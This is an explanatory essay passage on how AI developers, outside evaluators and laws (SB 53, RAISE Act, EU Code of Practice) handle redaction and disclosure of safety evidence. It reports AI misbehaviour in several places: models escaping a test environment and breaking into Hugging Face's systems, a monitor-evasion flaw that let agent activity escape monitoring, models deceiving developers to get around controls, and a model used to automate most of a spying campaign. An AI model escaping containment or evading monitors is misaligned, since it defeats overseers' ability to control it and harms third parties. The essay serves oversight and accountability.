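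These findings come from one country's analysts and do not excuse the Iraq estimate, which was overconfident. But they show that an agency can measure and correct its own habits. When Mandel and Barnes adjusted the stated probabilities to allow for underconfidence, calibration improved substantially. An agency could publish calibration scores for its secret forecasts without publishing the forecasts, giving readers some basis for trusting a new conclusion whose evidence they cannot see.

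### British forecasts about AI

The British government has published forecasts about AI that are old enough to check. In October 2023, it issued *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*. In May 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, published *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027*. The Centre bases its assessments partly on classified intelligence, so this is a sanitized assessment in the usual sense. The table sets six of their forecasts against the record:

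| Published | Forecast | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | Probably right, but by a narrow margin |
| 2023 | AI could help people assemble knowledge for chemical, biological or radiological attacks by 2025 | Plausible, but "could" has no probability to score |
| 2023 | Unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge | Too vague to fail |
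| 2025 | AI would almost certainly make parts of computer intrusions more effective | Right |
| 2025 | A divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and many that did not | Supported by the backlog of unrepaired flaws in 2026 |
| 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 | Depends on the definition |

The forecasts about automation are the most informative, because they could easily have been wrong. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the 2023 forecast still holds. But a reader who took "unlikely to fully automate" to mean that hackers would still do most of the work would have been badly misled. As with Iran's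 "program", whether the forecast was right depends on a definition that many readers would overlook.

The Centre's forecast to 2027 has the same difficulty. A scorer would have to decide whether an attack is fully automated if a person only picks the target, and how sophisticated it must be to count as advanced. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means about a 25 to 35 percent chance. At 30 percent, the forecast will score 0.09 if nobody thinks such an attack took place and 0.49 if everyone agrees that one did.

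Most of the flaws listed in Anthropic's public ledger are unrepaired, which suggests that the forecast of a divide held up well in 2026. The government's concern about biology is harder to judge. GPT-5.5's high score on the practical virology test supports it, but the score came after the period the 2023 paper forecast, and it does not show that anyone used a model to plan an attack.

Six forecasts are far too few to measure calibration, and different readers would choose different ones. The larger problem is that a government can achieve an excellent Brier score while telling readers little if it publishes only what will "almost certainly" happen, which means at least a 95 percent chance. Future forecasts would be easier to judge if each included a numerical probability, a date and a description of what would count as the event.

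### When AI developers publish

An AI developer decides both what to put in a model report and when to publish it. Some reports in 2025 appeared on the day of the launch, and others weeks later:

| Model or product | Public launch | First model report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16 | 22 days |
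| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | May 22 | None |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20 | 42 days |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google called the first public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. These labels matter less to an attacker than to the developer, since anyone with access to an experimental model can use its abilities.

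A report published on launch day lets customers and critics examine the tests before many people depend on the model, but it comes too late for outsiders to influence the decision to launch. It may also come well after the company's own staff began using the model, and for some dangers that date matters more. A model can speed up AI research inside the company without ever going on sale, and a thief could steal it before launch. A company can also report on a model that it is not offering to the general public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

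Periodic risk reports can cover internal use more directly, but they go out of date quickly. Anthropic published its first such report in October 2025, five months after launching Claude Opus 4. It was a pilot on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic's August 2026 report assessed the models the company had on July 15. On November 10, less than four months after that date, the company announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

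METR's review of the August report appeared only five days before that announcement. Outside evaluators can shorten such delays only if their agreements let them publish promptly. A developer could also shorten them by issuing a brief notice whenever its staff begin using a much more capable model, and publishing the full report later. The notice would need to state only the date, the thresholds under review and whether the last published risk report still held.

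## Outside readers who see the full version

Readers of a public report see only what the developer chose to release. An independent reviewer can read the full version and tell the public whether the released one is fair. Governments have given this job to legislative committees, appointed inquiries and panels of scientists with security clearances. AI developers have begun to give it to nonprofit evaluators, who publish third-party attestations.

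A reviewer who sees the full version can check whether the public version matches it and whether the evidence supports them both. The first check is easier. Anyone with both the classified and public American papers on Iraq from October 2002 could have found in an afternoon that the public one left out "we judge." A reviewer would have had to ask which weapons the source meant to catch the flaw in the British claim about weapons ready in 45 minutes.

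The reviewer needs access to the evidence as well as the text, permission to ask for more, and enough expertise to notice, for instance, that a test was too easy for its result to mean anything. The reviewer must also be independent, with nothing to lose from giving an unfavorable verdict. Finally, the reviewer must be free to publish the verdict and to describe what the organization under review has removed from it. Without this last freedom, a reviewer can still improve the restricted text, but the public won't know whether that happened.

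### Committees, inquiries and scientific panels

Public bodies tend to meet some of these conditions much better than others:

| | Legislative committee | Appointed inquiry | Cleared scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Wide, often with power to demand documents | Usually wide, but the government sets the terms | Mostly what the agency supplies |
| Expertise | Professional investigators, few specialists | Members chosen for the task, often former officials | Specialists in the subject |
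| Independence | Separate from the agency, but members belong to parties | Members are outside the government, but it chose them | Members may work in the field under review, and the agency may pay for the study |
| Freedom to publish | The executive usually decides what stays secret | The government usually decides | The agency usually decides |
| Time taken | 13 months (Iraq's weapons); over five years (CIA interrogations) | Five months (Butler); seven years (Chilcot) | A few months (H5N1 papers); five years from completion to release (power grid) |

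Legislative committees often see the most of all outside readers. But when the Senate Intelligence Committee finished its 2004 report on Iraq, the CIA, whose work the report criticized, first proposed blacking out close to half of it, and the senators had to negotiate to publish those passages.

The committee's study of the CIA's interrogation program took much longer. Staff began it in 2009, and the senators approved a text of more than 6,000 pages in December 2012. They published only a summary of about 500 pages, two years later, after months of argument with the CIA and the White House over redactions. During the dispute, CIA employees searched computers that the committee's staff were using, and the agency's director later apologized. A 1976 Senate resolution lets the committee ask the whole Senate to publish over a president's objection, but senators have preferred to negotiate.

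In October 2019, the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson its finished report on Russian interference. He cleared it for publication only after the general election that December, so voters could not read it before voting. It was published in July 2020, once a new committee had formed.

An appointed inquiry can work faster if its task is narrow, as Lord Butler's was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war took seven years, partly because of a long argument with the head of the civil service over Tony Blair's exchanges with George W. Bush. Under the inquiry's protocol, the government made the final decision on publishing such material, but Chilcot could state in the report that it had withheld something he wanted to include.

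Scientific panels have the most expertise but probably the least leverage. In 2007, a National Research Council committee completed a study of how terrorists might attack the American power grid. The Department of Homeland Security, which had sponsored the study, classified all of it, although the authors believed it contained nothing secret. The Council asked for the guidance behind this decision but did not get it. In 2012, the department released nearly the whole text.

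Expertise can also conflict with independence, because the people who know a narrow field best usually work in it. Michael Osterholm made this complaint about the flu researchers who advised the H5N1 board.

In all these cases, the body under review, or its government, largely controlled publication. Chilcot's right to say that something was missing would have exposed very little of what the government wanted to keep secret. AI evaluators have since obtained similar rights.

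### METR's terms with AI developers

METR was at first careful not to call its work an audit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* denies that the organization had intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Its access and its freedom to publish have since varied from one project to the next:

| Work | What METR saw | Redaction and publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
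| Review of Anthropic's first sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, with further evidence on request | METR commented publicly on Anthropic's redactions | Redactions justified on balance; risk low |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models and much private information | No company could veto the public report, but each could redact or anonymize its private information, or leave silently | AI agents could plausibly start running without permission, but could not make this highly robust |
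| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The unredacted report, in two versions | METR assessed the redactions on four criteria | Risk very low but not negligible; several supporting claims weak |
| Review of Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Private materials, including some from its previous review | METR reviewed both the original and the planned changes | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate |
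| Investigation at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Transcripts and staff, but no chance to query the model involved | OpenAI could redact any private information beyond an agreed description of the work | Detailed public report |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, August–October 2026 | Extensive private data | Anthropic could redact any private information; METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it | Most of the evidence METR found most informative removed |
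| Continuing access at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | No veto; redactions only in set categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | METR to publish its results |

The October 2025 review came closest to a plain comparison of the full and public versions. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. METR concluded that the public version marked its redactions accurately and that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified them on balance. But METR did not expect the methods it had then to hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

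A reviewer's comments can improve a report but also remove the signs that it was weak. To address this, METR published separate reviews in March 2026 of two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, dated February 11 and March 3. It advised readers to use the first review, which covered the text as METR had originally received it. If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen Anthropic's argument only as it stood after outside criticism.

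METR also disclosed that it was more confident in its conclusion because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer who judges a model before its release won't have it.

The same issue was more serious in May. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR also drew on private evidence from its previous review of an Anthropic report, including a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from that report's public version. If METR had attested only that "we agree that the risk is very low", the statement would have been true but would have concealed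 its main criticism.

### The four-company pilot

METR was unusually frank about the limits of its early 2026 pilot. Each company received a private report and approved which of its private facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this as an improvement on earlier arrangements under which METR needed companies' approval to publish some evaluations.

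But a company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, for any reason and without the public finding out. If six companies joined such a pilot and two withdrew after receiving damaging private reports, the public report would describe only the four with acceptable results. METR's actual report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether others had started.

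METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and mentioned them only when it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. Some supporting details were removed without specific notice. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a customer or legislator might have wanted them.

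METR stood by its conclusions despite these compromises and called for clearer disclosure standards. Because it disclosed the compromises, readers know to discount the report, but not by how much. The pilot also shows that a company without a veto can still have a great deal of control. If it can redact any private fact, it can gradually remove the evidence for a finding, even though the evaluator is free to publish the rest.

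### From visits to permanent desks

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested a model over the internet, which told them little about how the company used it internally. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past the systems that monitor its AI agents. One flaw the employee found was that changing a single setting made the monitor misclassify an agent's activity, so much of that activity was likely to escape monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for placing evaluators inside companies, since METR had called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

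The investigation at OpenAI followed an incident in July, when the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, planned to spend two days on site but spent six. The extra visits let them clarify questions and address limitations in earlier drafts. Even so, they could not directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

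In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently. *An update on independent evaluators*, which Anthropic published on October 15, 2026, explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company would give evaluators deep access and have them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise, to own no shares in the company they assess, and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

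EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their findings and can require redactions only within predefined categories, but it decides what falls into them.

How much this restrains Anthropic depends on which categories of information it may remove. As Charnock and colleagues describe Amodei's proposal, a company could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover a lot. METR studied research speed under the older, broader rule, but most of what Anthropic removed would probably also count as commercially sensitive, so the narrower rule might not have let METR publish much more.

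Fixed categories for redactions help most if the evaluator can say publicly that a company has misapplied them. METR judged Anthropic's redactions favorably in October 2025. Giving a public judgment will be harder when METR thinks a redaction is unjustified and Anthropic insists on it.

### SecureBio and OpenAI's assessors

In biology, an evaluator may want to withhold more than the developer does, so SecureBio decides for itself which hazardous details to leave out. It checks the details against an existing set of material that models should refuse to provide, or consults academics, civil society groups and governments.

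Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal. They may not remove poor or unfavorable results, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context. These rules expand on the AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

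SecureBio also withholds a private set of questions from developers and reports only total scores, so that a company cannot train its next model to do better on particular tasks.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Of the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the most detailed are those for Apollo, which studies whether models could secretly work against their developers. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, including a list of the questions they could not assess. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including the evidence for their conclusions, but it may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

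Under an unusual rule, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and careless remarks, but it relies on the company to confirm evidence about itself. An engineer's private doubt about a safeguard may be the most useful thing an on-site assessor hears, but it is also hard to establish from documents.

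OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the new agreements but thinks they fall short of that promise, because assessors receive only some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. The public may learn little from such work, even if it makes the models safer.

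### Government institutes

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can work with colleagues who hold secret information about weapons and attackers, which few private evaluators can do. This helps them judge whether a model's answer would be useful to an attacker. In late 2024, when both institutions had "Safety Institute" in their names, they jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Earlier that year, the UK institute had published results for five unnamed models. Those results described the general state of the technology, but readers couldn't use them to hold any one company to account.

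Neither body has had a general right to see an unreleased model. Anthropic had worked with the UK institute before, but in September 2026 it declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Ticong's account relies on unnamed people who told the Financial Times that the decision had caused concern in the British government.

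The US government's AI testing institute did not need permission to test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, because anyone could download them. But the institute belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. A government institute may be independent of the company it reviews and still have an interest in the result.

### What an attestation should disclose

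The STREAM standard accepts attestations in place of sensitive details, and one could have filled a gap in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. An attester could have read the 33 private questions on biological weapons and stated in one sentence, without revealing any of them, whether they required a model to recall facts or to plan a procedure.

Compare two invented attestations. One reads: "Independent experts reviewed our biology tests." The other reads:

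> We had three weeks and read every question, answer and grading key. The public summary is accurate. The developer removed two passages, and readers need one of them to check the claim that novices gained little. We asked for the results of an earlier trial and did not receive them.

Both would let a company say that outsiders had checked its work, but only the second lets a reader judge how thorough the check was. The second would help an attacker no more than the first.

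Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure for evaluators who work inside a company:

| Level | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| Statement that a review occurred | The company, purpose and dates | Readers may take participation as a sign of safety |
| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't check the supporting evidence |
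| Detailed report | Also the methods, evidence and unresolved questions | More work, and more material for the company to redact |

They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The company would have a limited time to correct errors and request narrowly defined redactions. The evaluator would keep control of the text and state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The company would then publish its response to each important recommendation.

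Either kind of report could also come with an exit clause, which lets the company block publication of the findings but not hide that a review took place. This is better than the silent exit in METR's pilot, because readers can draw conclusions from a review that ends without a report. The clause may also persuade a nervous company to take part. But a company has most reason to use it when the findings are bad, so Charnock and colleagues leave it out of their recommendations and want guarantees that developers can't block publication.

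Some findings are too dangerous to publish at any level of detail, so the evaluator needs another way to report them. Charnock and colleagues suggest going first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to a government agency, which could receive a largely unredacted report. Someone with the power to act would then see the evidence, although the public would still have to trust them to act on it.

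### Goodwill, money and capture

The most serious objection to these arrangements is that the companies can end them. Anthropic could turn away the UK institute, and any of the four companies in METR's pilot could have left without explanation. A reader commented beneath METR's report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Companies may also invite reviewers when they expect good news and delay reviews when they do not.

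Companies do benefit from outside review. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one of the monitoring bugs that METR found. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident had caused great cost and delay to its research, so finding such weaknesses early can save money. But a private review brings these benefits as much as a public one does, so they give a company a reason to admit evaluators and much less reason to let them publish.

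Companies also have reason to be cautious. An evaluator's files may contain the secrets of several competitors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Reviewers can reduce the risk of theft by working on company laptops in company offices. A court may also order the disclosure of an outside reviewer's work, as a US court did when it made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Careful agreements can manage such disclosures but not rule them out.

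Outside readers' financial ties are another source of doubt. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Beth Barnes, earlier wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from some of these employees and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR still makes significant use of the companies' models for free, and it can't do its research without them. SecureBio accepts payment for the cost of some assessments if the money doesn't depend on the results. It also discloses whether it was paid, which helps readers notice a possible bias but doesn't remove it.

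Evaluators can be captured even if the company doesn't pay them. Those who share an office with its staff for a year may come to see its problems as the staff do, or hope to work there. Other industries have rules to limit this. Certain senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they supervised. Evaluation organizations could adopt a similar waiting period, rotate their staff, or have colleagues who work elsewhere check the findings. These measures are harder to apply in AI because few people are qualified. A long waiting period would make recruitment even harder, and with rotation, each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

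The value of an endorsement depends on how often the reviewer would have withheld it. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a developer's safety argument is sound, and a friendly reviewer endorses 95 percent of sound arguments and 60 percent of unsound ones. The reviewer's approval should raise the reader's estimate only to about 86 percent:

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.86

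If the reviewer endorsed only 10 percent of unsound arguments, the same approval would raise it to about 97 percent.

METR's record gives mixed evidence about whether it is a captured evaluator or an honest one. It reviewed Anthropic's reports four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and agreed each time that the risk was low. A captured evaluator would write that, but so would an honest one if the risk really was low. METR's criticisms are more informative, because an evaluator anxious to please would probably have left them out. In May, METR called the evidence inadequate, and in November it thought Anthropic might already have crossed a warning threshold.

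*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a more general answer, publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult questions of judgment. It would also be easier to recognize an evaluator that was too friendly to developers. Cotra, who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, points out that it included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. Cotra also doubts that developers' current claims about losing control of AI are precise enough to verify, and wants evaluators to produce new evidence rather than only check what companies have written.

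This answer works less well where the evidence is itself hazardous. Outside scientists can examine how METR counted an agent's actions, but each one who examines a working recipe for a pathogen becomes another person who has it. For such material, the public will continue to depend on a few readers with access, and on whether anyone other than the company can guarantee that access. Anthropic has compared its own evaluators to bank examiners, who do not need a bank's invitation, and aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

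## What AI laws require developers to publish and let them withhold

A company can end a voluntary outside evaluation, but it can't opt out of a law. California has required large AI developers to publish safety information since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026. Illinois has also enacted a law on advanced AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with those of California and New York. The rules in California, New York and the EU all let developers remove sensitive material from what they publish, so it matters who else sees the full text.

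### California's SB 53

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A company that builds an equally capable model with less computing power has no duty to report on it, and better algorithms make this more likely each year. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition.

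The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

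Risk from information that is already public in a similar form doesn't count, unless the other source is also an AI model. A developer may therefore include library material in the baseline for measuring uplift, but not the output of a rival's chatbot. This exclusion could also let a developer leave out the real uplift a model provides when it picks out useful facts from public information.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages these risks, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, and handling of models that only its own staff use. It must review the framework every year and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. An ordinary model report can serve this purpose.

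SB 53 requires developers to publish the report no later than the launch. For a model above the computing threshold, a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but a company would struggle to claim that exemption for an "experimental" product that anyone could use for ordinary work.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* allows a developer to make redactions that are necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", and keep the unredacted information for five years. A compliant notice might read, "We removed two sentences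 that name the pathogens in our test, to protect public safety."

But developers have to justify only what they redact, and California requires them to publish only summaries of the risk assessments. A company that leaves an awkward result out of its summary therefore has no redaction to justify. It could write "We tested the model on biology tasks and found it below our threshold" without redacting anything. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer need not publish the number of test questions, the score or the margin of error, which are among the basic items in the STREAM standard.

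The public learns even less about models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to the California Legislature (2025), lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosures and made them confidential. They are also exempt from the state's public records law. A developer may therefore use a model to speed up its research for months before launch while describing it only in documents that the public cannot request.

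SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its own framework. In principle, this covers a public version of a report that leaves out doubts stated in the private one, but the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A statement like Anthropic's "but not yet by a factor of 2" would be hard to challenge because it may have been literally true.

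Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Employees who have seen the full text are best placed to notice an unjustified redaction. The law protects those who work on critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general or a federal authority, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated this law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The company may not forbid such reports by contract or punish employees for making them.

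California is willing to sue a leading developer. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announces a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not a redaction.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) uses almost the same wording as California's law for the grounds for redaction, the duty to justify each redaction and the five-year retention period.

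A large developer in New York must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while one in California must describe how it "approaches" each one. A more important difference may be the state agencies' power to make rules. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules "as needed", a broad power that California's agency lacks. New York could use it to specify, for example, what a summary of test results must contain or how precisely a company must explain a redaction.

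The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and creates no right for private citizens to sue. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, and that registration for large developers has opened.

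As in California, developers send summaries about internal use to a state office in confidence. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* lets the office pass them to other government bodies but exempts them from public records requests. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange such reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would let more officials, but not the public, see the evidence.

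Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In both states, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it causes death or injury, though a model deceiving its developer to get around controls can count even if no one is hurt. If a model escaped a test and broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it. The public will see only anonymized, combined information about these incidents, in annual reports that California will publish from 2027 and New York from 2028.

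DWT thinks both laws could be prime targets of President Donald Trump's order that federal agencies challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so a secrecy clause in a contract for classified testing might override the duty to publish.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU requires developers to give officials much more information than either state does, but may leave the public with less. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Developers that don't sign it, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the act.

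Signatories write a full report on each such model and give it to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. They may deliver it up to 15 business days late if they send an interim report at once and the office thinks they are acting in good faith. The office receives the text without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

For each relevant test, the full report must include at least five random samples of what evaluators gave the model and what it produced, so that an official can judge whether a biology test required planning or just memory. The report must also explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. Three leading developers all left this information out of their public reports in spring 2025.

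The developer has to publish a summarized version, with high-level descriptions of the risks and safeguards, only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The developer first decides what is necessary. It may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and unlike in California, it does not have to mark or justify each removal.

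Another chapter of the Code covers technical documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep this documentation for at least 10 years and give it to the AI Office on request, but publishing it is only recommended.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act's duties on these models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company, including for supplying misleading information, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market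 before August 2025 into compliance.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments instead. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

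The accord had no dates until early December, when the White House published them. As Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports, each company has agreed to do the following:

- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

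The roadmap is the only item on this list that a company has promised to announce. The auditor's findings are not on the list, and Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire a firm on December 31, keep the results to itself and still meet every deadline. The deadlines also don't settle what the auditor must be allowed to see or who counts as qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, even though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements.

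Readers can learn more from the companies' agreements with METR, SecureBio and Apollo than from the accord's deadlines, because the agreements allow the evaluators to publish. The government has also been secretive about its own role in reviewing models. In September, advocacy groups were still asking the White House to release the voluntary framework for federal reviews that supports the June 2 executive order.

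### Who can see and challenge a redaction

The table includes the US rules on classified information for comparison.

| Rules, as of December 2026 | Who gets the full text | What the public gets | Who may challenge a redaction | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | The developer keeps it for five years; the state gets confidential summaries on internal use | A framework and model reports, with redactions | The attorney general, by suing | Up to $1 million per violation |
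| RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California, with a more detailed framework | The attorney general, by suing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable | The AI Office | A summary, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The Commission; EU residents can also request the full document and appeal a refusal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
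| White House Accord, voluntary | The deadlines name nobody | A roadmap for safety controls | The deadlines provide no route | The deadlines set no penalty |
| Executive Order 13526, in force | Officials with clearance and a need to know | Whatever agencies declassify | Members of the public and officials with access, up to an appeals panel | Discipline for the officials responsible |

EU residents can use the EU's general law on access to documents, rather than the AI Act, to ask the Commission for a report it holds. They can challenge a refusal in the EU's courts or complain to its ombudsman. But the law protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, so a developer's full report would be difficult to obtain. California and New York exempt the confidential summaries from their public records laws, so residents there can't request them this way.

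### How the limits on government secrecy compare

Under Executive Order 13526, officials may not classify information to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. They must also leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about whether it needs to be secret. Officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently break these rules can face a reprimand, suspension or dismissal, though agencies rarely punish anyone for classifying too much.

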